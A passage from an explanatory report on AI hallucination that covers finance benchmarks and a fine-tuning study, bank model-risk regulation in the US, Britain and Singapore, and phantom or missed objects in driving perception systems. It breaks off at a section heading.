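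Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) in May, but it scores only 51.5% on the harder second version. Models have therefore improved by more than the small gap between 64.4% and the leading score on the second version suggests. Vals AI has since replaced the second version too.

Performance depends heavily on the task. The top score was 84.8% for analysing earnings, 52.0% for comparing companies' valuations and only 34.5% for building financial models. Long calculations are prone to error because each step uses the result of the one before. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each step of a 20-step valuation right, and the steps are independent, it has only a 54% chance of getting them all right. Vals AI also gives two different figures, 50.9% and 55.8%, for how often the strongest model passed every check on a question.

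Subtracting any of these scores from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. On Finance Agent, for example, a model can lose points for inventing a number, leaving one out or running out of time.

### Can financial training make a model invent more?

Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on specialised examples. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made more financial errors after it was fine-tuned on financial text.

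They compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing and the other on those examples plus about 2,500 more covering financial questions and calculations. Each model summarised the same 240 inputs, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from real annual reports. Half contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money, so a faithful summary would contain none either.

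Li and Liu sorted hallucinations into three levels by how hard they are to detect. At the first level, which is overt, a program can look for currency signs and check the amounts against the source. At the second, there is no currency sign, so the program has to extract every number and check whether the source supports it. At the third, the summary contains no numbers, so the program has to interpret the sentence. The table gives the share of summaries that the automatic detector flagged at each level.

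| Level | Example | Original | Trained on writing | Trained on writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives a 98% rate of overt hallucinations for the last version, but the detailed results show 218 of 240 summaries, or 90.8%. The original model's 5.4% rate is probably too high. Nearly all its flagged summaries came from real excerpts that contained dollar amounts, and Li and Liu attribute these flags to the model copying them correctly.

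The original and fine-tuned models differed most when the input contained no amounts of money. The original model added an amount to one of 120 summaries, while the fine-tuned versions did so in 97% and 90%. Many of the additions were stock phrases. The version trained only on writing used "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries, and the version with the wider training used "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. An excerpt from Nvidia's annual report put data centre revenue growth at 142%, but one version gave it as 13% and the other as 11%. Both also added a revenue figure of $1.3 billion that was not in the excerpt.

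Li and Liu argue that fine-tuning taught the model what a financial summary usually contains, so it supplied revenue, growth and cash flow whether or not the input mentioned them. Poor arithmetic does not explain this. Another version, trained only on calculations, came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model never did. But the calculation examples did not show it when to leave a number out. This resembles the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in general tests.

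Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone to check whether the larger training set had caused the extra hallucinations in the version with calculations. This model produced overt hallucinations in 64.6% of summaries, fewer than either of the other fine-tuned versions, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered more than their number. The comparison is imperfect because the model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, leaving less opportunity for hallucinations.

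Li and Liu also conclude that fine-tuning made hallucination worse at all three levels, but in their figures the original model had the highest rate at the third level. They attribute this to the detector flagging faithful paraphrases such as "remained stable". That is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, in which the detector exempts a claim if its key word appears in the input. The detector also missed 46% of the third-level hallucinations that two human annotators agreed on and 47% of the second-level ones, but only 1% of the overt ones.

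The rise in overt hallucination is therefore well supported, but only for one small model trained briefly on synthetic examples. It shows that brief fine-tuning can greatly increase hallucination, not that it has done so in every financial model. Fin-RATE gives some independent support, since its four finance-tuned models hallucinated more than the other groups, but this evidence is weaker because it does not compare each model with its own untuned version.

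### A bank's design for checking extracted data

Extracting one field from a document is easier to check than writing a summary, because each value should have a definite place in the source. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who both work at the Canadian bank CIBC, describe how a bank might do this. In their example, a model is asked for the effective date of a loan agreement dated 15 March 2024 and answers 1 January 2024.

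Their design has three tiers of checks:

- The model tier extracts the value several times and looks for disagreement or low confidence.
- The context tier checks whether the value fits the description of the field. If the instructions were unclear, developers rewrite them.
- The data tier compares the value with other sources, such as the bank's databases.

Errors that remain after a correction go to another tier or to a person. Each tier's findings also go to the other tiers, so repeated mistakes in one field can lead to better instructions or more training.

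Checking a model's answers for disagreement catches errors only when they vary. If the model wrongly answers 1 January every time, the error passes the check. Pesaranghader and Li acknowledge this limit. The stock phrases in Li and Liu's experiment would probably pass too. Comparing the date with a separate record is a stronger check, as long as the record did not come from the same model.

Pesaranghader and Li recommend fine-tuning as one remedy, using examples that reward the answer "Not Stated" when a field is missing. Li and Liu's results are compatible with this, because their training examples did not teach the model when to withhold a number. The plan is reasonable, but the case study does not show that it works. The study lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits of the design but reports no error rates before or after.

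### The same mistake in a summary, a chatbot and a payment

The cost of a financial error depends on whether someone catches it before anyone commits money or makes a decision based on it. *FAITH* (2025), a benchmark based on the annual reports of large US companies, warns that hallucination rates of 10–20% could have outsized effects in portfolio management or regulatory reporting. The following invented cases show where errors can be corrected.

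In an analyst's summary, a model reports Northmere's 2025 revenue as $52.6 million instead of $48.2 million. A buyer prices the company at twice its revenue and offers $105.2 million, which is $8.8 million too much. Comparing the summary with the filing before making the offer would fix this in minutes. A second signature would help only if the second person also opened the filing. Once the buyer has signed a binding contract, correcting the summary does not recover the overpayment.

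Pesaranghader and Li mention a chatbot that misstates the limits of an insurance policy. Suppose it tells a customer that a policy covers $50,000 of flood damage when the limit is $5,000. If the insurer notices before a flood, it can correct the answer and the customer can buy more cover. After a flood, refunding the premium would not pay for the repairs. Honouring the chatbot's answer would pay for them, but the insurer would bear the loss. Customers who never make a claim may never find out that the answer was wrong, so complaints would understate the number of errors.

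An AI agent can carry out actions as well as produce text. Suppose one reads an invoice for $48,200 as if it were in thousands and prepares a payment of $48.2 million. A payment limit or a second approval can stop the transfer, but end-of-day reconciliation can only find it after it has been sent, along with any other mistaken transfers the agent has made by then. Recovering the money depends on whether the recipient still has it and will return it. If the bank refunds its client, it bears whatever it can't recover.

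The benchmarks give a rough idea of h in the harm formula for exam-style questions. They do not measure how many errors a firm catches in time or how often the rest lead to a loss. To estimate those, a firm would need its own records of corrected reports, refunds and mistaken payments, and would have to note which errors began with a model.

### When many firms use the same model

Many financial products can be built on one foundation model, so a single fault could affect many firms at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of misreading a particular filing. If their errors are independent, one firm gets it wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model in the same way and always make the same mistakes, the average is still one firm, but there is a 1% chance that every firm gets it wrong.

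Errors shared by many firms matter most in markets. If one firm sells shares because of a false revenue figure, it may lose money to better-informed buyers, but if a hundred firms do the same, they could push the price down, and the fall might seem to confirm the false figure. Shared errors also weaken the common practice of checking an analysis against another firm's.

Li and Liu's experiment shows how a shared error could begin. They set each model to always pick the most probable next word, so identical copies given the same input would normally produce the same summary. Half the summaries from the version with wider training contained the same figure, $1,011 million, and any firm using a copy would have received it too. Detectors can also miss the same errors. In Chen and colleagues' test, the detector caught every planted error for 80 of the 454 questions and missed all of them for four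 others.

Firms can reduce the overlap in their errors by using different models, instructions and document searches, though models from different developers may still fail on the same difficult passage. Both experiments tested models in isolation, so neither shows how often real firms' errors coincide. Researchers could measure that by giving several firms' systems the same filings and counting how often they produce the same wrong answer.

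## What proof of reliability do financial regulators ask for?

Financial regulators ask a bank to have a sound procedure for checking its models, and mostly leave the bank to decide how many errors it will accept. None of the regulators discussed here sets a numerical limit on errors. In the United States, the main guidance on that procedure has excluded generative models since April 2026. Laws that forbid misleading customers and require explanations for credit refusals still apply to what those models write. In November 2026, one regulator also gave its examiners a framework that covers hallucination.

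### How a bank checks a model

Banks call the procedure model risk management. US regulators set it out in a 2011 document called SR 11-7, after the 2008 financial crisis exposed serious failures in banks' risk models. The current version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

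A bank keeps an inventory of the models it is building or using, such as one that forecasts which borrowers will default (fail to repay), with enough detail to judge each model's risks. It then decides how material each model is, based on exposure, which is how much business depends on the output, and purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks above one that doesn't. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in how people use it. A model that forecasts defaults on $20 billion of mortgages would need far more scrutiny.

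Reviewers then validate the model. They examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. In outcomes analysis, they compare its forecasts with what happened. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to force a change. After approval, the bank monitors whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less accurate, and adjusts or rebuilds it if they have.

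Banks usually validate a model before they first use it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, if it takes more care over the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use.

Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. This partly addresses the risk of many products relying on one foundation model. But each bank looks only at its own models, so this step would not reveal that a hundred banks had misread the same filing.

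### Why outcomes analysis suits a forecast better than a summary

If the default model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years, so 260 defaults would be strong evidence that the model was too optimistic. In practice, defaults rise together in a recession, so the bank needs a wider range. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even so, the bank gets a large set of results without extra work, because every borrower either repays or defaults.

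Someone has to compare a summary of a company's filing with the filing itself to check that it gives the revenue for the right year, because no later event will reveal the mistake. A bank may lend on the basis of a false summary and still be repaid, which would make the summary look accurate. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, it would take 100 hours to check the 300 summaries without hallucinations needed to support a claim that the hallucination rate is below 1%. The bank would need to repeat the work after a major change to the model.

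Forecasts and summaries also fail in different ways. If a borrower with a predicted 2% chance of default does default, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, and only the results for many borrowers can show whether the model is accurate. A summary that misstates revenue is wrong regardless of how accurate other summaries are, and their accuracy doesn't help the person who relied on it. A limit on average error therefore protects a loan portfolio better than it protects an individual customer.

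Some generative tasks are easier to validate. If a model extracts a date from a loan agreement, the bank can compare the date with a separate record, as in the design by Pesaranghader and Li. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess because nobody can read a language model's reasoning from its billions of parameters. Where theory is impractical to evaluate, SR 26-2 suggests alternatives such as comparing the model with other models, which helps only if the others don't make the same mistakes.

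### What changed on 17 April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The table draws on a comparison in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

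| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without an underlying theory |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC later added one of $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
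| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Models from vendors | Obtain the vendor's evidence, validate independently, plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it, analyse its outcomes |
| Legal status | Guidance, without a statement that it was unenforceable | Guidance that expressly sets no enforceable standards |

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking.

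CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, had called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation even for AI, but asked for a clearer text, arguing that it would make AI easier to adopt.

In the new disclaimer, the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. But a footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same distinction by promising no criticism for non-compliance "alone". An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but could object after showing that unchecked forecasts had led to reckless lending.

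Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management.

Both versions of the guidance define a model by its quantitative estimates, so a program that writes summaries arguably never met the definition. The footnote's exclusion matters more when a generative model produces a number, such as a credit score based on an applicant's documents. A large bank now has detailed guidance for validating a conventional statistical scoring model, but not for a language model that does the same job less predictably.

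### Room for a new technology, or a gap?

Regulators may have chosen to wait. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the exclusion to rapid progress, which makes definitive guidance impractical, and stresses that banks must still deal with the risks. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

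The same opinion article criticizes the agencies for removing SR 11-7 without a replacement, though it accepts that the guidance fitted language models badly and was slowing careful deployment. The concern is greatest for groups of AI agents, in which each agent works from another's output. An early mistake can affect every later step, and checking the agents one at a time may not reveal it.

The article also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress review what agencies issue. The finding did not by itself make the guidance binding on banks, so it is weak support for the idea that SR 26-2 is more binding than it appears.

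The critics have the better argument. The agencies had reason not to prescribe a particular test, since a detailed one written in April might well have been obsolete by autumn. But they could still have asked banks to measure errors on their own documents and repeat the measurement after each update, a requirement that would make sense for any model.

In April, the agencies promised a request for information, a public call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request was still being planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there has been no sign of its publication since. The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC acknowledges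 agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. The request is about technology and cyber risk, so it doesn't replace one about how banks should validate what a language model writes.

### The OCC's questions for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework that its examiners can use to assess generative and agentic AI. After an executive order, the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its new term for artificial intelligence. The term doesn't imply that a system outperforms people. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved the content.

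The central principle of the OCC's framework is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest of the four illustrative tiers as tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. The top tier covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) places real-time credit decisions in the top tier, with AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers one tier below.

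The framework addresses hallucination more directly than SR 26-2. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough for a system that changes often or gives different answers to similar prompts. The OCC encourages banks to test for hallucinations and notes that false statements about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies can harm customers and create legal liability. Suggested safeguards include limiting what a system may tell customers and verifying answers when more is at stake.

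Correcting errors quickly is another safeguard, and the OCC suggests that a bank may identify everyone affected by a failure. Suppose a chatbot tells customers for a week that a $25 fee is $15. Refunding only the customers who complain would miss those who never noticed the difference. To find them, the bank needs a record of every answer the chatbot gave.

The OCC also warns against approval without real review. Reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an output or stop the system. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may define in advance when a system should abstain or pass a question to a person, in terms precise enough to test. For example, the rule could be "Do not state a fee unless the current price list contains it" rather than "be accurate about fees".

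These are suggestions, however. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

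It also covers only the institutions the OCC supervises, which are mainly national banks and federal savings associations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

Examiners were asking about AI before either document appeared. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. In June, unnamed sources said that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks where they used AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and whether they could shut it off. By October, the questions also covered how banks limit and audit AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as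 stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The reported questions are mostly about keeping control of a system, so a bank could answer all of them well without knowing how often its summaries are wrong.

### Duties that still apply

The broadest duty, to operate safely and soundly, allows regulators to act against dangerous practices even when no guidance covers the technology. How much it protects depends on how readily examiners use it. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her letter concerned cyber risks, but the same policies would affect an examiner who found a bank using a language model carelessly.

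Banks also remain responsible for products they buy, even if a vendor replaces the underlying model. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework covers notice of such changes and contractual responsibility for model errors. General guidance on vendors dates from 2023. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement that would have banks match their oversight to the risk of each relationship and let them accept some remaining risk. The new guidance would not be enforceable either, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*.

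Consumer protection law is stricter. US law prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and the OCC says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. A false statement about an interest rate can mislead a customer just as much when a chatbot makes it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, also entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. Suppose a scoring model rejects someone because their debts are too high, but the language model drafting the letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The letter sounds reasonable, but the applicant may spend a year building up a credit history instead of paying off debt.

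If a lender refuses 200,000 applicants a year and 0.5% of its letters give a false reason, 1,000 people are given a false reason. In a safer design, the scoring system selects the reasons and ordinary software inserts them into a fixed letter, without a language model. Identifying the true reasons is harder if a language model made the decision, because its explanation may be plausible without describing what determined the result. The OCC's framework therefore covers whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for a refusal notice. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by classing the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

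Brokers have a separate overseer, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its rules require communications with the public to be fair and balanced and prohibit false or misleading claims, whether a person or a model wrote them. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA gives misinterpreted rules and incorrect client or market data as examples of hallucinations. It suggests that firms test for accuracy, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people check for errors, though the report creates no new legal duties. A firm could use such logs to calculate its own hallucination rate.

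### Britain and Singapore include generative models

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. They cover banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The five principles concern identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk.

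The procedure resembles the American one, but the British definition of a model covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so it can include a system that writes text. *One inventory, one lifecycle* by Moody's, which sells risk management services to banks, also describes SS1/23 as extending to decision-support tools and AI components built into a bank's processes. A British bank has a clearer reason to inventory and validate such a system, though it still has to work out how to measure errors in text.

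The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and judge how material each one is by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance is a useful criterion because it affects the share of errors that are caught.

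| Document | Does it cover generative models? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (United States) | No | Guidance that sets no enforceable standards |
| OCC framework (United States) | Yes | A resource for examiners |
| FINRA's 2026 report (United States) | Yes | Observations about how existing rules apply |
| SS1/23 (Britain) | Yes, if they meet its definition of a model | Supervisory expectations |
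| Singapore's AI guidelines | Yes | Proposal of November 2025 |

### How a bank would have to choose its own limit

None of these documents gives a maximum hallucination rate. SR 26-2 refers to performance thresholds, but the bank sets them, much as a device maker chooses its own limits under ISO 14971. A single limit for the whole industry would make little sense, because the acceptable error rate for an internal draft is very different from that for a payment instruction. Regulators could require banks to state and justify a limit for each important use, but none of these documents does so for hallucinations.

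A bank could use the harm formula to make such a justification. Suppose its chatbot answers 2 million questions about fees a year, nobody checks the answers, and 5% of wrong answers cost a customer money. If the bank tolerates 100 such losses a year, its highest acceptable error rate is 100 ÷ (2,000,000 × 0.05), or 0.1%. To support that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to test 3,000 representative answers and find no errors. A bank that tolerated 1,000 losses could accept an error rate of 1% and would need to test only 300 answers without finding an error. Both banks could still be liable for individual false statements, but the regulators' documents contain no figure that would rule out either limit.

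## What does hallucination look like in a driving system, and how often does it occur?

A driving system can hallucinate a pedestrian who isn't there, a green light that is really red, or a speed bump on a flat road. In one set of simulated pedestrian scenes, 3% to 72% of vision-language models' descriptions contained hallucinations, depending on the model and the scene. Driverless cars on real roads have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their crash records don't show how often the cars hallucinate.

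### From the sensors to the brakes

According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), cameras give detailed images, lidar uses laser light to measure distances in three dimensions, and radar keeps working in rain, fog and darkness. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, and localization software works out where the car is. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes accordingly. If perception adds a pedestrian who isn't there, the later stages treat that pedestrian as real.

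| Stage | Possible use of generative models | What a hallucination could do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Creating synthetic scenes, labelling recorded footage | Teach or test the system with false examples |
| Perception | Describing the scene | Add an object, or give a real one the wrong movement |
| Prediction and planning | Writing out reasoning and proposing a path | Make the car brake or drive on for a false reason |
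| Control | Usually none | Carry out a mistaken plan |

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) covers several uses of these models that are in development. Sathyam and Li work at Zoox, a robotaxi company, but their paper surveys research and does not describe Zoox's cars. Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, can produce driving scenes. A large "teacher" model can also label footage used to train a smaller model. If the teacher labels thousands of postboxes as pedestrians, the smaller model may learn to brake for postboxes.

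Some developers combine several stages of the onboard system in a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models. Nvidia's Alpamayo writes a short explanation, then generates a path from both the images and the explanation. ORION answers three questions in turn, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, and condenses the answers into a signal for its planner. EMMA, a Waymo research model, writes a four-part rationale before giving a path. All three are published research models, but publication alone doesn't show that any of them drives paying passengers.

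### Why fewer phantoms can mean more missed pedestrians

An invented object can cause needless braking or swerving, and a missed object can cause a collision. Raising a conventional detector's threshold, the minimum confidence score it requires to report an object, leads to fewer invented objects but more missed ones. The figures below illustrate this for a set of images containing 1,000 real pedestrians.

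| Minimum score | Invented pedestrians | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 400 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 120 |

Many low-scoring detections are shadows or reflections, but some are real people half hidden behind a van. Only a detector that separates people from shadows more clearly can reduce both false detections and missed people.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to react needlessly. If one missed pedestrian is as bad as 20 needless reactions, 0.5 is slightly better than 0.3 in this example. If it is as bad as 100, 0.3 is clearly better. A developer who cares most about pedestrians will therefore accept many phantoms at this stage and rely on later checks to remove them.

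### How a phantom causes a crash, and what can stop it

Suppose a car on a highway at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) falsely detects a pedestrian and brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. It stops within 75 metres. The driver behind is following 30 metres back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. That driver needs 120 metres to stop but has only 105, so the cars collide. A driver following 60 metres back would stop in time.

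If the phantom disappears after half a second and the car releases the brakes, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres before the driver behind reacts. A brief phantom is therefore much less dangerous than one that lasts.

Tracking objects over time can filter out brief hallucinations. Suppose a phantom object appears at a given spot in 1% of frames, independently each time, and the car reacts only after seeing an object in three consecutive frames. The chance that any given three frames all contain the phantom is one in a million. At ten frames a second, this rule delays braking for a real pedestrian by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at highway speed travels about 6 metres. But tracking won't filter out a false detection caused by a picture of a person on the back of a bus, because the picture appears in every frame.

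A second type of sensor can help when a camera detects a picture on the back of a bus as a real object, because lidar would measure a flat surface. The overall benefit depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. In this example, each sensor falsely detects an obstacle in 1% of cases and misses 1% of real ones, and the errors are independent.

| When the car brakes | Invented obstacles that cause braking | Real obstacles missed |
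|---|---|---|
| Camera reports an obstacle | 1% | 1% |
| Camera and lidar both report it | 0.01% | 2% |
| Camera or lidar reports it | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of camera, lidar and radar report it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two sensors to agree has the same drawback as raising the threshold. A third sensor can reduce both kinds of error, but by less than the table suggests, because conditions such as heavy fog can impair cameras and lidar together. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues note that many systems also combine sensor data before identifying any objects. This can use more of the information, but it leaves no separate lidar result that could override the camera's.

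A separate trajectory check compares the planned path with an independent record of which space is occupied. It can reject a path through a parked truck even if a vision-language model has described the road as clear. Preventing needless braking is riskier, because the check would have to cancel the braking and might be wrong to do so. A compromise is to slow gently for an object that only one source reports and brake hard once another confirms it. Lidar can show that nobody is standing at the kerb, but if someone is there, it can't disprove a false claim that they are about to step out.

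### Invented and missed objects in photographs

Researchers often test models on single photographs, so they can check each answer against the objects in view. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) scores hallucinations and omissions separately. Its hallucination rate is the average share of object types in a model's answer that are not in the scene. Its critical omission rate is the share of images in which the model misses at least one safety-critical type. If the scene contains a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist and the model reports a car, a pedestrian and a bus, one third of its answer is hallucinated, and the image counts as a critical omission because the cyclist is missing. Both scores count types rather than individual objects, so inventing a second pedestrian beside a real one would change neither.

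Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, counted individual objects instead. They hand-labelled the vehicles, traffic lights and people on the road in 1,000 daytime photographs of Boston from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They then had three older models list the objects in each photograph: the openly available LLaVA, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5-preview.

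| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Images with no error of either kind | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |

GPT-4.5-preview invented 98 more objects than GPT-4o but missed 532 fewer. It does better on the study's headline "hallucination" rate, at 71.3% of images, because that rate combines both errors. By this report's definition, it hallucinated more than GPT-4o, with about 0.25 invented objects per image compared with 0.15. It could still be the better choice for a car, since missing a cyclist is often worse than inventing one.

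The prompt may explain some of the omissions. It limited the models to what was clearly visible, so a model that left out a distant car might have been following instructions. The two annotators reported perfect agreement, but they had reviewed each other's labels rather than labelling the same images independently, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels were right.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that needs no human labels and could in principle run in a car. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four descriptions supported the first. The check rejected 305 of the 310 descriptions that the researchers counted as wrong (98%). But it also rejected 633 of the 690 they counted as right, so a car using it would have few descriptions left to act on. That count of 690 correct descriptions is hard to reconcile with the main test, in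 which LLaVA described only 7.8% of images without error. Responses took about six seconds on average, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 80 metres.

### Confidence in bad visibility

A car could slow down or hand over to another system when its model is unsure, but this works only if the model's confidence falls when its answers get worse. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether it does in five models, all with 10 billion parameters or fewer because larger ones may be too slow or costly to run in a car. They added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to the images in four sets of driving questions.

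Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, correctly answered 42.1% of 1,117 questions about objects in street scenes when the images were clean and 29.5% when they had glare. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% with clean images to 93% with glare.

Alpamayo 1.5 did better on the same questions, answering 50.0% correctly on clean images and 43.6% when the lens was partly blocked. But on clean images, a measure of its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Making the model abstain when that measure was high would therefore have removed right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

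Bad visibility affected accuracy much less on questions from French driving theory tests, where most models' scores changed by about two points or less. Models may be able to answer some of those questions from general knowledge of traffic rules. Mammen and colleagues also tried a technique that emphasises the relevant parts of an image. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions with clean images by 7.4 points, but made its confidence less reliable.

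These results measure whether the models' answers were right, not whether a car would have braked or crashed. A wrong count of parked cars may have no effect on driving. The models also worked without lidar, radar or a separate trajectory check. If GPT-4o's rate of 0.15 invented objects per photograph applied directly to a car processing ten frames a second, the car would report more than 5,000 of them an hour.

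### Choosing the description that others support

*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing hallucinations by comparing several descriptions of the same scene. The method converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stacks the lists into a matrix. It then uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the few patterns that account for most of what the descriptions share. It scores each description by how much of it those patterns fail to explain, and picks the one with the lowest score.

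The researchers tested it on 300 nuScenes images with three small models. GPT-4o checked the descriptions sentence by sentence against the dataset's labels, and people then verified the results.

| Method | Descriptions without a hallucination | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| One description from one model | 71% to 80% | Not reported |
| Models revise their descriptions after reading one another's | 79% to 82% | 1.72 to 2.56 seconds |
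| Low-rank method with all three models | 87% | 0.84 seconds |

The abstract claims a 19% improvement over unfiltered output, but the table shows a gain of 7 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also shrank the images and chose settings that would provoke more errors, so the starting rates don't represent the models at their best.

The larger weakness is that the method selects for agreement rather than accuracy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help when all the models hallucinate the same object. It could also introduce an omission by discarding a correct description because only one model detected a cyclist. In the researchers' example, the winning description is vague, mentioning several parked cars, a person near the kerb and light traffic. Their test counts hallucinations but not omissions, so it would not detect this problem.

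### When a false sentence slows the car

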